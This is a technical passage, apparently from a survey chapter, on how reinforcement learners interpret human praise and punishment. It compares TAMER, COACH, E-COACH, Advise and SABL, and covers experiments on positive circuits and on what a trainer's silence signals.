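When the dog always barks, sitting earns +10 and standing earns +5. Praise for sitting shrinks as the probability p of sitting rises, and reaches 0 when the dog always sits. Standing earns praise while p is below 0.5, because it is still better than what the dog usually does. Above 0.5 it earns punishment, which reaches −5 when the dog always sits. An owner who reported exact advantages would never praise a perfectly trained dog, because no action has a positive advantage under an optimal policy.

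The proposal also predicts that praise and punishment balance. The average advantage of the dog's own choices is

p(10 − 10p) + (1 − p)(0 − 10p) = 0,

and the same holds for any policy. Yet people usually praise more than they punish. Perhaps trainers compare the learner with how it behaved a little while ago, so that most steps of an improving learner look good. This can't be the whole explanation, because Eggers and colleagues found a surplus of praise for recordings of a robot that wasn't learning. Advantage seems to be a better model of how feedback changes during training than of its overall level.

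### Averaging feedback from different stages

Suppose the dog's program treats feedback as coming from a fixed reward function and averages the feedback for each action. The dog tried standing twice and sitting once while it still barked at everyone. It then sat nine more times, and by then the owner expected it to sit.

| Action | Worth to the owner | Feedback received | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
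| Stand | 5 | +5, +5 | 5 |
| Sit | 10 | +10, then 0 nine times | 1 |

The program now ranks standing above sitting, although each number was the exact advantage when the owner gave it. The owner measured the two +5s against a dog that barks and the nine 0s against a dog that sits. More data would eventually correct an error caused by random noise, but here more sitting makes the error worse. After 99 zeros, the average for sitting is only 0.1.

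An attentive owner can correct the mistake. When the dog stands, the owner gives it −5, which lowers the average for standing to about 1.7. A second −5 lowers it to 0, and the dog goes back to sitting. But the owner has to keep watching after the dog seems to have learned.

The mistake also depends on how the program treats silence. If the owner stopped pressing, TAMER would skip the nine silent steps and keep its estimate of 10 for sitting. Faint praise would still cause the mistake, because nine presses of +1 would bring the average for sitting down to 1.9, well below the 5 for standing.

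### When advantage can serve as a reward

A learner could also treat advantages as rewards and maximise their discounted sum. This is harmless if the owner's baseline never moves. Suppose the owner always compares the dog with one old policy, whose values are V₀. With certain transitions, the feedback is

f = R(s,a) + γV₀(s′) − V₀(s).

The last two terms are an example of potential-based shaping. Designers often add bonuses to a programmed reward to speed up learning, and these can backfire. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, recalls a simulated cyclist that rode in circles because it earned a bonus for progress. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer picks a function Φ(s), called a potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step. Over a whole sequence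 of states, these bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀).

When the discounted bonuses are added up, every term cancels except the starting state's potential, which is the same whatever the learner does. The bonuses therefore don't change the ranking of policies. The cancellation requires γ below 1 and a bounded potential or, in episodic tasks, only that the potential is zero at the end of the episode. The learner's γ must also match the one in the bonus.

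If the owner's baseline is frozen, the potential is V₀. Suppose the baseline is the half-trained dog from the path, which goes into the garden from tile 2 half the time. With γ = 0.9, its values on tiles 1, 2 and 3 are 1.8, 2 and 10. Measured against this dog, the three forward steps to the door earn 0, +7 and 0. Their discounted sum is 6.3, which is the original return of 8.1 minus the baseline's value of 1.8 on tile 1.

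The owner's feedback contains plenty of praise but creates no positive circuit. Even with the +7, the dog loses reward by pacing between tiles 2 and 3. Stepping back from tile 3 earns 0.9 × 2 − 10 = −8.2, so one loop is worth 7 − 0.9 × 8.2 = −0.38.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that if the frozen baseline is the best possible policy, the best action in every state gets feedback of exactly 0 and all others get less. The learner can then take the action with the highest immediate feedback, and γ doesn't affect which policies are best.

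Knox and colleagues used simulated preferences to study programs that learn from comparisons between clips. The advantages that such a program estimates contain errors. Adding up the estimates can go wrong when the highest one in some state isn't 0, and the damage depends on which loop of behaviour has the highest total. Because small errors can bring back loops with a positive total, they recommend acting on the estimated advantages directly.

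A frozen baseline is not what the advantage proposal describes, though. Under that proposal, the trainer's baseline rises with the learner's policy. If Vₜ gives the values of the policy at step t, the discounted sum of feedback becomes

Σγᵗfₜ = Σγᵗrₜ − V₀(s₀) − Σγᵗ[Vₜ(sₜ) − Vₜ₋₁(sₜ)],

where the last sum starts at t = 1. Each time the learner's policy becomes more valuable, the formula subtracts the gain.

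Suppose that γ = 0.99 and the dog at the door switches permanently from barking to sitting. The switch is worth 10/(1 − 0.99) = 1,000 to the owner. But the owner's baseline rises by 1,000 one step later, which subtracts 990 and leaves the dog with a single +10. If the owner also gives an average of +0.2 whenever the dog chases its tail, and never gets used to it, tail-chasing is worth 20, so a dog that maximises its return will chase its tail rather than sit.

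Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko showed in 2012 that a potential can change during learning if the bonus is γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s), which uses the updated potential for the state the learner arrives in. An owner would have to make each press account for the improvement the dog is about to make, partly because of that same press. Bahrpeyma warns that when the potential depends on the learner's own policy, the guarantee applies to an enlarged problem that includes the policy in its state, and doesn't automatically carry over to the original task.

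### COACH

MacGlashan and colleagues avoid both averaging and adding up feedback. If the trainer already supplies the advantage, an actor-critic learner can do without its critic. They call the resulting algorithm COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). Its basic update is

θ ← θ + αf∇log π(a|s),

where θ stands for the policy's parameters, α is a learning rate, and ∇log π(a|s) is the direction of change that makes action a more likely in state s. Positive feedback moves the policy in that direction and negative feedback moves it the opposite way.

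Suppose the policy scores each action and uses the softmax function to turn higher scores into higher probabilities. After feedback f, the score of the chosen action rises by αf(1 − π(a|s)), and the score of each other action b falls by αfπ(b|s). If the dog sits with probability 0.2, α = 0.1 and the owner gives +10, the score for sitting rises by 0.8. The nine later 0s don't change the scores, so the dog keeps what it learned from the +10. A faint +1 also makes sitting slightly more likely.

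The update follows a known result about policy gradients. If the expected feedback equals Q(s,a) minus any amount that doesn't depend on the action, repeated small updates improve the expected return until they reach a local optimum. The advantage, Q(s,a) − V(s), meets this condition because V(s) doesn't depend on the action. A trainer who gives the same extra praise for every action also does no harm on average, because the extra praise cancels out.

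Real-time use requires two additions. To allow for the trainer's reaction time, the program assigns feedback to the state and action from d steps earlier. Like the prosthetic arm's learner, it also keeps an eligibility trace, so that one press affects a series of earlier actions:

e ← λe + ∇log π(aₜ₋d|sₜ₋d), θ ← θ + αfe.

The closer λ is to 1, the longer earlier actions stay in the trace. COACH can keep several traces with different values of λ, and the trainer chooses between them, for example by using different buttons.

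### Training a TurtleBot

MacGlashan and colleagues tested COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, which chose one of five movements every 33 milliseconds. The trainer, one of the researchers, used a games controller to give feedback of −1, +1 or +4. The program assigned each press to the action six steps (about 0.2 seconds) earlier. For presses of −1 and +1, λ was 0.95, so an action's share of the credit halved about every 0.45 seconds. For +4, λ was 0.9999, so an action from two minutes earlier still had about 70% of its weight, and one press could reward a whole sequence of actions.

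The robot learned five behaviours, each in under two minutes, including the time to check the result. Three were fairly direct: following a pink ball, approaching it when far away and backing off when near, and backing away when near and turning away when far.

The other two behaviors built on earlier lessons. To make the robot travel back and forth between the ball and a cylinder, the trainer taught it to approach each object separately and turn away on arrival. To teach it to find the cylinder, the trainer used luring, a method from animal training. The trainer first taught the robot to follow the ball, then used the ball to lead it to the cylinder and gave a +4 reward for the whole approach. Afterwards the robot went to the cylinder without the ball.

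TAMER, using the same image features, learned only the three direct behaviours. It could not learn luring because it credits a press only to actions from the last 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. It failed at moving between the two objects because, after training with the cylinder, it lost part of what it had learned about the ball and drifted off course.

The researchers then set up a case to show the cause. The trainer gave the robot many rapid rewards for staying still when it saw the ball, which added up to a strong signal, and then taught it to move forward when it saw only the cylinder. When both objects were in view, the robot correctly stayed still. The trainer rewarded this with a single press, and the robot drove forward.

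The averaging problem recurs on a real robot because TAMER treats each press as a sample of the value it should predict. Suppose it predicted 6 for staying and 4 for moving (the researchers don't give the actual values). A reward of +1 is then evidence that 6 was too high, and the correction can push the prediction for staying below 4. With COACH, any positive feedback for staying makes staying more likely.

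The study is a demonstration with one trainer, who had helped design COACH and deliberately used the feedback strategies it supports. The researchers built the unlearning case to make TAMER fail, so it doesn't show how often ordinary trainers would run into the problem. The robot used a variant of the update that changes the action scores directly instead of following the gradient of the policy, and the convergence argument doesn't cover that variant.

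### Deep COACH

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019) extended COACH to learn from raw screen images in Minecraft. Like Deep TAMER, their system starts with an autoencoder, which they trained on 10,000 images collected by acting at random. The feedback then trains only two small layers of the network.

To learn more from each press, Deep COACH stores stretches of up to ten steps, each ending with a press, and trains on them repeatedly. The policy may have changed since the press, so the program multiplies each stored action's contribution by the ratio of its current probability to its probability at the time. In theory, this also makes the effect of the trainer's outdated baseline cancel on average, because the baseline raised or lowered the feedback for all actions in a state equally. But the correction assumes that the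 learner picks actions at random according to its policy, and Deep COACH always takes the most probable action. Arumugam and colleagues accept this departure from the theory because trainers find a random mix of actions hard to judge.

Deep COACH also includes a strong bonus for keeping the action probabilities fairly even. A few button presses are then enough to change the most probable action, so the trainer quickly sees an effect.

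Two of the researchers trained the system on two tasks, walking to a gold block in the middle of a room and patrolling the room's edge clockwise. Deep COACH learned each with fewer than a hundred presses and 10 to 15 minutes of training. Deep TAMER also learned to reach the block, but needed many presses before its behaviour changed at all. On patrol it stopped frequently, and in some trials it forgot the task and never recovered. Deep COACH also had lapses but usually recovered after a few updates.

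The patrol task would be awkward to teach with a simple programmed reward. Arumugam and colleagues point out that a learner rewarded for reaching each corner and punished for crossing the middle would stay at one corner and keep collecting the reward.

Trainers gave Deep COACH less feedback as it improved, which the researchers take as a sign of policy-dependent feedback. This is weak evidence on the first task, where most of the early feedback was negative, because a trainer with fixed standards would also punish less as the learner made fewer mistakes. The end of the patrol task is better evidence, because the trainers were giving almost no feedback and had stopped praising the learner for doing the right thing. However, the only trainers were two experts who knew the theory, and there were only five trials of one task and three of the other.

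### E-COACH and other kinds of feedback

A designer can't know in advance that a trainer will report advantages, so Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) asked in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* whether COACH would also work with other feedback. They considered three kinds: the immediate reward R(s,a), a 1 when the action matches a target policy and a 0 otherwise, and the advantage.

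They found that the original COACH can settle on a poor policy with the first two types of feedback. Its real-time version never applies the discount factor γ, so it behaves as if γ were 1. In one of their examples, going left earns a total reward of about 14, most of it later, while going right earns 10 immediately. Going right is better when γ is below 0.6, but COACH would still learn to go left.

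Shah and colleagues' version, episodic COACH (E-COACH), multiplies the update at step t by γᵗ. Its trace resets at the start of each episode and doesn't decay within it. They prove that E-COACH converges with all three kinds of feedback, though the general guarantee allows it to converge to a local optimum or a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but a nearby policy is better.

1. With immediate rewards, the trace links each action to all the feedback that follows it. Rearranging the updates shows that each action gets credit for the discounted sum of later rewards, which is what a standard policy-gradient method would give it.

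2. With feedback of 1 or 0, they treat the numbers as a reward function. Following the target policy forever earns 1 + γ + γ² + …, and any deviation removes at least one of these terms. The target policy is therefore optimal.

3. With advantages, the expected feedback for every later action is zero, because the average advantage under the current policy is always zero. The trace adds noise but no bias, and each action gets credit for its own advantage.

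The second argument assumes the task never ends. On the path to the door, the target policy earns a reward of 1 three times before the walk ends, for a total of 2.71 at γ = 0.9. A dog that steps forward from tile 1 and back from tile 2 earns 1 on every other step, for a total of 5.26 if it continues forever. This loop is a positive circuit, so the guarantee doesn't extend to every task that ends at its goal.

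Shah and colleagues also compared E-COACH with Q-learning and an early version of TAMER on a 10-by-10 grid. They ran each algorithm ten times, for 150 episodes of at most 1,000 steps.

| Simulated feedback | E-COACH | Q-learning | TAMER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate reward | Succeeds | Succeeds | Does poorly |
| 1 for the target action, 0 otherwise | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Advantage | Succeeds | Succeeds | Has difficulty |

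TAMER fails with immediate rewards, as expected, because it leaves all planning ahead to the trainer. The evidence on advantage feedback is mixed. Shah and colleagues mention other simulations by MacGlashan and colleagues in which TAMER did well with it, and suggest that TAMER could succeed if its predictions kept up with the changing advantages, since the best action always has the highest advantage.

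In the example of the dog at the door, the program could start each prediction at 0 and move it halfway towards each new number, instead of keeping a plain average. After the same feedback, it would predict 3.75 for standing and about 0.01 for sitting, so the dog would still make the mistake. But a single −5 would lower the prediction for standing to about −0.6, and the dog would sit again. The harm a fixed model does therefore depends partly on how quickly it discards old feedback.

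Q-learning's success with advantage feedback is harder to explain. The feedback and the policy each change in response to the other, and Shah and colleagues have no proof that they converge. Their simulations also used exact feedback, without the delays, gaps and bias toward positive feedback that come with human trainers.

### Fatigue, hidden policies and fading updates

A simpler explanation for declining praise than a rising standard is that trainers get tired. Cobot's users and the trainers in the Minecraft study may have been bored. MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and designed the virtual-dog experiment partly to rule it out. Everyone had watched two walks before judging the crucial step, so fatigue doesn't explain why one group praised it and the others punished it. However, the experiment doesn't show how much of the decline in other studies was due to fatigue.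 In the patrol task, feedback increased when Deep COACH forgot something and then almost stopped, which suggests that those trainers had stayed alert.

Trainers also can't see the learner's policy. To report exact advantages, they would have to "peer inside" the learner, as MacGlashan and colleagues put it. In practice they estimate the policy from a few actions. Deep COACH makes this especially hard, because a learner that gives sitting a probability of 51% looks the same as one that gives it 99%. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), a study of user interfaces, observes that researchers have paid little attention to how users can judge whether their feedback improved the policy.

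Some of these misjudgements are harmless. If the owner misjudges only how well the dog usually does in a state, the feedback for every action there shifts by the same amount, and this shift cancels on average in the basic COACH update. Misjudging what the dog will do next is more serious, because the error affects some actions more than others and can change which action the dog learns. For example, an owner may praise a step towards the door without realising that the dog will turn into the garden on the next tile.

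Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani (2020) object in *Interactively Shaping Robot Behaviour with Unlabeled Human Instructions* that COACH's policy gradient becomes small when an action's probability is close to 0 or 1, so the trainer may struggle to correct a settled habit. Suppose the dog barks with probability 0.99. A press of −1 lowers the score for barking by only 0.01α, compared with 0.5α if the dog barks half the time. Praise for sitting has a large effect, but the dog sits at most once in a hundred visits on average.

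Najar and colleagues left this as a prediction. The Minecraft study offers some support, because the original COACH sometimes got stuck repeating one action and no amount of feedback changed it. Arumugam and colleagues suspected a different cause, the direct mapping from complex images to a few actions, but their bonus for even probabilities helps whichever cause is right. The TurtleBot's update avoided the small gradient by changing the scores directly, so its quick training is weak evidence about whether the basic COACH update would have trouble with strong habits.

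### Recent classifications

Bahrpeyma sorts methods by what they do to the reward. TAMER and Deep TAMER count as reward replacement, because the learner maximises predicted human feedback instead of a programmed reward. COACH counts as guidance alongside the reward, because the feedback acts on the policy's gradient. None of the three methods adds a bonus to an existing reward, so the guarantee for potential-based shaping doesn't apply directly to them. Bahrpeyma accepts that human feedback is closer to an advantage than to a reward, and suggests that the same may be true of other signals that measure a learner against its current ability. It is an open question whether treating those signals as rewards makes learning unstable.

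*Pref-GUIDE* (2025) describes similar variation as inconsistency. In feedback from 50 people on three tasks, it found that almost identical stretches of behaviour received very different ratings at different times. A rising standard could produce this pattern, but so could slow reactions or inattention. If the differences are errors, a program should try to remove them, but if they reflect progress, removing them discards information about how the learner is improving. Telling the two apart requires showing people the same step from learners with different habits, as the virtual-dog experiment did.

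## Praise as a message rather than a quantity to collect

When an owner gives a dog a biscuit for stepping forward, she may be encouraging it to do so again, or she may be telling it that the step was right. In 2019 Ho and colleagues turned this distinction into two hypotheses about trainers. The first is that trainers supply incentives for a learner that tries to maximise its reward, and the second is that they send signals to a learner that tries to work out which behaviour they have in mind.

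The hypothesis that a learner treats praise as a message and the hypothesis that it treats praise as a quantity to collect make the same predictions when the task is a single choice, such as pressing one of several levers. Their predictions differ over a series of steps, because a learner that wants to collect praise may repeat a praised step to get more.

### Two models of the learner

The reward-maximising learner treats feedback f as ordinary reward and chooses the actions that maximise its discounted sum.

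The action-signalling learner assumes that the trainer has a target policy π* in mind. After each press, it uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of every policy the trainer might be teaching:

P(π*|h) ∝ P(π*) × P(f₁|s₁,a₁,π*) × P(f₂|s₂,a₂,π*) × …

Here h is the history so far and P(π*) is the probability of the policy before any feedback. Each of the other factors is the probability that a trainer teaching π* would give that feedback for that action. In each state, the learner adds up, for each action, the probabilities of all the policies that recommend it, and takes the action with the highest total.

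In the version that Ho and colleagues tested, feedback of strength f is e^(2f) times as likely after a right action as after a wrong one. With feedback from −1 to +1, the strongest praise is 7.4 times as likely after a right action, half-strength praise is 2.7 times as likely, and zero is equally likely after either, so the learner learns nothing from it. Further praise for the same step only makes this learner more certain that the step was right, so it has no reason to go back and repeat the step for more praise.

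### The argument from positive circuits

The two learners respond differently to a positive circuit, which traps a far-sighted maximiser but not a learner that reads praise as a signal. Ho and colleagues use this to infer what trainers are doing:

1. A trainer who meant feedback as an incentive would avoid positive circuits, or remove them once the learner exploited them.
2. People create positive circuits and keep them.
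3. People therefore don't mean their feedback as an incentive, and signalling explains it better.

The first experiment tested whether people create circuits. The dog had to cross a three-by-three lawn from the bottom left to a house at the top right, going up twice and then right twice. The four tiles at the bottom right were garden. Thirty-nine people rated 24 single steps, each by a different dog, which together covered every possible move. They used a slider that ran from an electric shock (−1) through scolding, doing nothing and praise to a few treats (+1).

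One loop goes up the path, round the corner and back to the start through the garden. It contains four steps that a signalling trainer would reward and two that she would punish. On average, people's feedback for the whole loop added up to +1.20.

A person might give such feedback while believing that dogs hate scolding too much to endure it for praise. The researchers therefore asked participants what a dog would prefer, and 35 of the 39 thought it would choose two scoldings and four praises over nothing. Given these answers, 36 of the 39 had "knowingly" created at least one positive circuit. In a separate check, the feedback of 38 participants would have sent a reward-maximising agent with γ = 0.99 back to a tile it had already visited.

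Words such as "praise" and "scold" might have encouraged people to treat the slider as a way of talking to the dog. In a second version, 40 people had a scale with only physical rewards and punishments (shock, tap, rub, biscuit) and another 40 had a scale with only verbal ones. Thirty-six people with the physical scale and 35 with the verbal scale created a circuit.

### Do people keep the circuits?

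Rating single steps by unfamiliar dogs is an odd way to teach. In the second set of experiments, people instead taught one dog for several "days". They believed the dog was responding to them, but the researchers had scripted its improvement. After two perfect days, the dog walked the loop through the garden on the eighth and last day. Feedback for the loop averaged +0.67. Ho and colleagues published the first results in 2015, and the researchers' analysis from that year found that total feedback was positive for 24 of the 37 participants.

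When seven perfect days came before the loop, the average fell to +0.19, not significantly different from zero. People still praised the correct steps along the path, but only about half as strongly as at the start. This result is the weakest evidence for the second premise. Ho and colleagues reply that other circuits may have remained, and that anyone trying to remove this one could easily have made its total negative. Still, a trainer weaning a dog off rewards would also be expected to praise it less after success.

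In the third set, the learner actually learned. Ho and colleagues ran three studies with 180 people each and gave every participant one of six learners to train for ten days, with at most ten steps a day. Two were action-signalling learners. The other four maximised reward, two by Q-learning and two by planning with a complete map. In each pair, one learner started out expecting no reward and the other optimistic about steps it hadn't tried.

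The dog took a random action a fifth of the time in the first study and never in the second. In the third study, a four-year-old called Alex replaced the dog and had to reach the bathroom along a wooden floor without stepping on a white carpet.

In simulations run beforehand, all six learners mastered the task when a fixed pattern of feedback rewarded arriving at the house and punished mistakes. A pattern that also praised each correct step worked mainly for the signalling learners.

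The human trainers' results resembled the second pattern. They taught all the learners to stay on the path, but only the signalling learners reliably went on to the goal. The maximisers tended to stay on the path and collect praise. In the first study, planners did worse than Q-learners, and optimistic learners did worse than neutral ones, although planning and optimism both help a learner find the highest reward.

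Participants reduced their praise for correct steps no more for learners that exploited it than for learners that did not. In the first study, they even gave the planners slightly more praise than the Q-learners.

### Could people just be bad at designing incentives?

The first premise depends on people being good at giving incentives when they want to. Ho and colleagues themselves describe positive circuits as a common mistake even among people who understand reinforcement learning. If experts create them by accident, an online worker who creates one may also have been trying to give an incentive.

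The word "knowingly" doesn't settle this. Participants judged what a dog would think of a list of scoldings and praises, but nobody asked whether they had noticed that their own answers, given in random order for 24 different dogs, formed such a list. Their judgements imply that the loop was attractive, but they may never have connected it with their own answers.

The third set of experiments is better evidence, because the dog walked back and forth in front of the trainer, who expected a bonus if the dog later did well alone. But a trainer can see that a dog is circling without understanding why. The researchers also describe two repairs, praising correct steps less and punishing backward steps more, but tested only for the first. In Knox and Stone's maze, most trainers of the far-sighted frogs did give mostly punishment. The maximisers' failure shows that whatever people tried was not enough,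 but they may still have tried to fix the problem.

There is strong evidence that people's ordinary feedback doesn't suit an agent that maximises long-term reward, but weaker evidence about what people intend by that feedback. A designer choosing an algorithm mainly needs the first finding.

Even if people do not give feedback as an incentive, it does not follow that they give it as a signal about actions. When the researchers grouped participants in the first experiment by their pattern of feedback, 15 of the 39 rated actions, as the signalling model predicts. Another 16 rated tiles. They rewarded any step on to the path, even one that led away from the house, although 11 of them had mentioned the house when describing the goal. The 2015 analysis used a different measure of similarity and found 17 in each group, with one participant whose feedback would have suited a reward-maximising learner.

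Neither hypothesis had predicted that some owners would rate tiles. On tile 2 of the robot dog's path, an owner who rates tiles praises both a step forward to tile 3 and a step back to tile 1. A signalling learner gets equal evidence for both directions, so it doesn't learn which way the door is. Ho and colleagues suggest that these people were teaching "stay on the path" as a first lesson, or expected the dog to recognise path tiles as a type. In either case, the praise would still be a message, but not the one the model decodes.

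Feedback that rates actions or tiles by an unchanging standard can meet the first four commitments of a fixed reward function and fail only the fifth.

### Which learners people teach best

In *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners*, Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) reason that people will be best at teaching the kind of learner they imagine they have. They prove that an ideal teacher, who knows the learner's current estimates and can give feedback of any size, can teach every learner in a broad family equally fast. If people teach some of these learners better than others, the difference should therefore reflect their assumptions about the learner.

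Their virtual dog moved along a row of four tiles with a door at the right end. It had to learn to head for the door from every tile, but it always started beside the door, so the trainer had to drive it away first and later teach it to come back. About 750 people each trained three dogs, with up to 40 steps per dog. Some trainers could see how each slider setting would change the dog's estimates, but this made little difference to success.

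| Learner | Dogs trained successfully |
|---|---|
| Q-learning, γ = 0 | 47–51% |
| Q-learning, γ = 0.1 | 47% |
| Q-learning, γ = 0.45 | 35–37% |
| Q-learning, γ = 0.9 | 22–25% |
| Action-signalling, adds up feedback for each action | 30–33% |
| Action-signalling, averages feedback for each action | 26–27% |

The decline with γ agrees with the earlier findings on long horizons. The poor results for action-signalling are more surprising, since people had taught such learners easily on the lawn. Chuang and colleagues show that the averaging version is a form of Q-learning with γ = 0. It differs from the most successful learner only in how quickly it discards old feedback. That learner had a learning rate of 0.9, so each new number almost replaced the old estimate.

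Suppose the trainer punishes the step to the door with −1 to get the dog moving, and later praises it with +1. The fast learner's estimate goes from −0.9 to +0.81. For the other two learners, the presses cancel out and the estimate is 0. A signalling learner treats all feedback as being about one target policy, so it does badly when a trainer first has to teach the opposite of what she wants.

The study therefore supports short horizons more strongly than any particular way of decoding messages. The task was unusual because it required a deliberate false lesson. The slider also limited feedback to between −1 and +1, whereas the proof allows feedback of any size, so this limit may explain some of the differences.

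### Why a learner might treat praise as information

In *Social is special*, Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) argue that learners also do better if they treat praise as information. In one of their examples, a mother smiles and encourages her toddler, who is struggling to open a box. The mother then leaves the room, and the child keeps trying until the box opens. If the smiles were the reward, the child should have lost interest once they stopped, just as an animal stops visiting a place that no longer has honey. Her persistence makes sense if she took the smiles to mean "you're getting there", which is still true after her mother leaves.

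This would also explain why trainers can stop praising a learner for a lesson it has mastered. A learner that has understood the message doesn't need to hear it again, whereas a maximiser has to keep receiving the reward. The example shows that the idea is coherent, but not that children or dogs learn this way. Ho and colleagues (2019) leave open whether real learners recognise rewards as communication. They also point out that the two uses of reward probably depend on each other, since dogs' liking for biscuits makes a biscuit a natural way to say "right".

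### Policy Shaping

Several learning methods treat feedback as evidence. The Advise algorithm, which Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues describe in *Policy Shaping*, treats each press as a label of "right" or "wrong" for the last action. It assumes that the trainer has one right action in mind for each state and that each label is correct with probability C.

Suppose the robot dog is on tile 2, where it can step forward, back or into the garden, and its owner is right 80% of the time. Before any feedback, each action has a probability of one third of being the right one. The dog steps forward and the owner praises it. If forward is right, the chance of praise was 0.8. If one of the others is right, the praise was a mistake, which had a chance of 0.2. By Bayes' rule, the probability that forward is right becomes

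(⅓ × 0.8)/(⅓ × 0.8 + ⅓ × 0.2 + ⅓ × 0.2) = 0.67.

Later the dog steps back from tile 2, and the owner punishes it. The probability of this punishment was 0.2 if stepping back is right and 0.8 otherwise.

| Action | Before feedback | After praise for forward | After punishment for back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 33% | 67% | 76% |
| Back | 33% | 17% | 5% |
| Garden | 33% | 17% | 19% |

Punishing one action makes both of the others more likely to be right. If the owner had instead praised the forward action a second and third time, its probability of being right would have risen to 89% and then 97%. Each repetition adds less as the dog becomes more certain, whereas for a reward maximiser the tenth +1 is worth as much as the first, apart from discounting.

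Advise can also use a programmed reward. A separate algorithm estimates from that reward how likely each action is to be best, and the learner multiplies these probabilities by the ones it gets from the owner's feedback. If back is ahead of forward by 4 to 1 based on reward, and forward is ahead by 4 to 1 based on feedback, the two cancel out.

Griffith and colleagues tested this with a simulated trainer on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, a game about crossing a busy road. With constant, correct feedback, Advise gained more than methods that turned the feedback into rewards. When the trainer commented half the time and was right 80% of the time, Advise still did best on Frogger but came third on Pac-Man. Adding the feedback to the game's reward sometimes sent the learner into endless loops, and on Frogger the researchers had to keep the added reward very small to prevent them.

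A reviewer for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS made the fair objection that Advise does turn labels into values, because it counts "right" labels minus "wrong" ones for each action. Chuang and colleagues similarly show that one action-signalling learner amounts to adding up the feedback for each action. These methods still avoid adding feedback across successive steps, which is the kind of addition that creates the problem of positive circuits.

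Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz, in *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, extend the approach to tasks with too many states to keep a count for each. A neural network uses noisy labels on similar states to estimate whether an action is right. So far they have tested it only in simulation.

### What silence tells the learner

Advise learns nothing from a step that gets no label. *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2014) uses silence as evidence too. It models a trainer with three probabilities: ε that she misjudges an action, μ⁺ that she stays silent about an action she considers right, and μ⁻ that she stays silent about one she considers wrong.

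In one of their simulations, a trainer who mainly gives praise has ε = 0.05, μ⁺ = 0.1 and μ⁻ = 0.9. The probability of silence is then

after a right action: 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.14,
after a wrong action: 0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.86.

Silence therefore favours "wrong" by about 6 to 1. If the trainer mainly punishes, the two values of μ swap and silence favours "right" by the same odds. If the trainer comments equally often on right and wrong actions, silence is not evidence either way.

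The first algorithm, SABL, must be given the trainer's error rate and rates of silence after right and wrong actions in advance. The second, I-SABL, needs only the error rate and infers the rates of silence. If explicit feedback has shown which action is right in one situation, I-SABL can check whether the trainer usually stayed silent after that action or after the others.

Loftin and colleagues asked volunteers to train a virtual dog to chase rats from a cornfield. The rats came from twelve points, and the dog could run in four directions. SABL learned the whole task in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% for a learner that ignored silence and 19% for one that counted it as zero reward. In a second study, I-SABL succeeded in 50% of sessions and SABL in 23%. SABL scored much lower there than in the first study, and the volunteers all came from dog-training forums, so it is safer to compare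 algorithms only within a study. Many volunteers also left without finishing. Because each rat was a separate one-step problem, neither study could show whether these methods escape positive circuits.

*Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015) reports that in 125 of 227 sessions, trainers usually rewarded right actions and stayed silent about wrong ones. In 93 they usually gave feedback on both, in six they mainly punished, and in three they rarely gave any feedback. So for most of these trainers, silence meant either "wrong" or very little.

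*Policy Shaping with Human Teachers* suggests the opposite. Twenty-six volunteers judged recorded games of Pac-Man and gave no feedback on 30% of the actions. A learner that took silence to mean "good" did better than one that ignored it or took it to mean "bad", even when the researchers had told trainers that silence would count as criticism. The survey by Zhang and colleagues describes the result as a match between instructions and interpretation, but the data don't fit that description neatly. The recorded play was better than random, so labelling every action "good" also helped more than labelling every action "bad". The finding may therefore reflect the quality of the recorded play more than what people mean by silence.

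The volunteers also taught better than a simulated expert limited to one winning strategy. The expert criticised good moves that weren't part of that strategy, while the volunteers could approve of several ways to win. This result is encouraging for the method, but it conflicts with Griffith and colleagues' assumption that each state has one right action.

### What these methods assume about the trainer

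In all of these models, the probability of feedback depends on the action and the trainer's target, but not on the learner's current policy. If feedback is closer to an advantage, the learner can misinterpret it. For example, the owner of the dog that greets visitors by barking, standing or sitting most wants it to sit. While it still barks at everyone, she praises it twice for standing and once for sitting, because both are better than barking. Advise treats praise as evidence that an action is correct, so with C = 0.8 it gives standing a 76% chance of being the right action and sitting 19%.

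Fading praise makes this worse for a learner that interprets silence. With the numbers above for a praise-giving trainer, one press of praise favours "right" by 19 to 1, but two silences favour "wrong" by about 38 to 1. By this reckoning, an owner who praises her dog for sitting, then twice says nothing because she now expects it, has told the dog to stop. Loftin and colleagues acknowledge that trainers may change their strategy in response to the learner, but their model treats a trainer's habits of silence as constant.

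The learner also needs a roughly correct model of the trainer. In Griffith and colleagues' simulations, a learner that assumed its trainer was right 55% of the time gained almost nothing from the feedback when the trainer was actually right 80% of the time. In Loftin and colleagues' simulations, a learner set up for a punishing trainer failed to identify the task in most runs when the trainer used praise instead, because it treated silence about its mistakes as approval.

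Treating mistakes as independent is another risk. If the owner is wrong about a step, she will probably be wrong about it every time. After she mistakenly praises the step five times, a learner that assumes each press is 80% likely to be correct will be more than 99% sure that the step is right.

Finally, the learner has to start with some idea of what people might want to teach. On the lawn, one of Ho and colleagues' signalling learners considered all 2,592 possible policies equally likely. The other considered only the 398 that would be best for some assignment of +1, 0 or −1 to each tile. People needed more time to teach the second learner that only the house mattered, because it took praise on the path to mean that the path itself was valuable. This happened even though its shorter list of policies should have made learning faster.

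## Fitting a fixed reward model to live feedback

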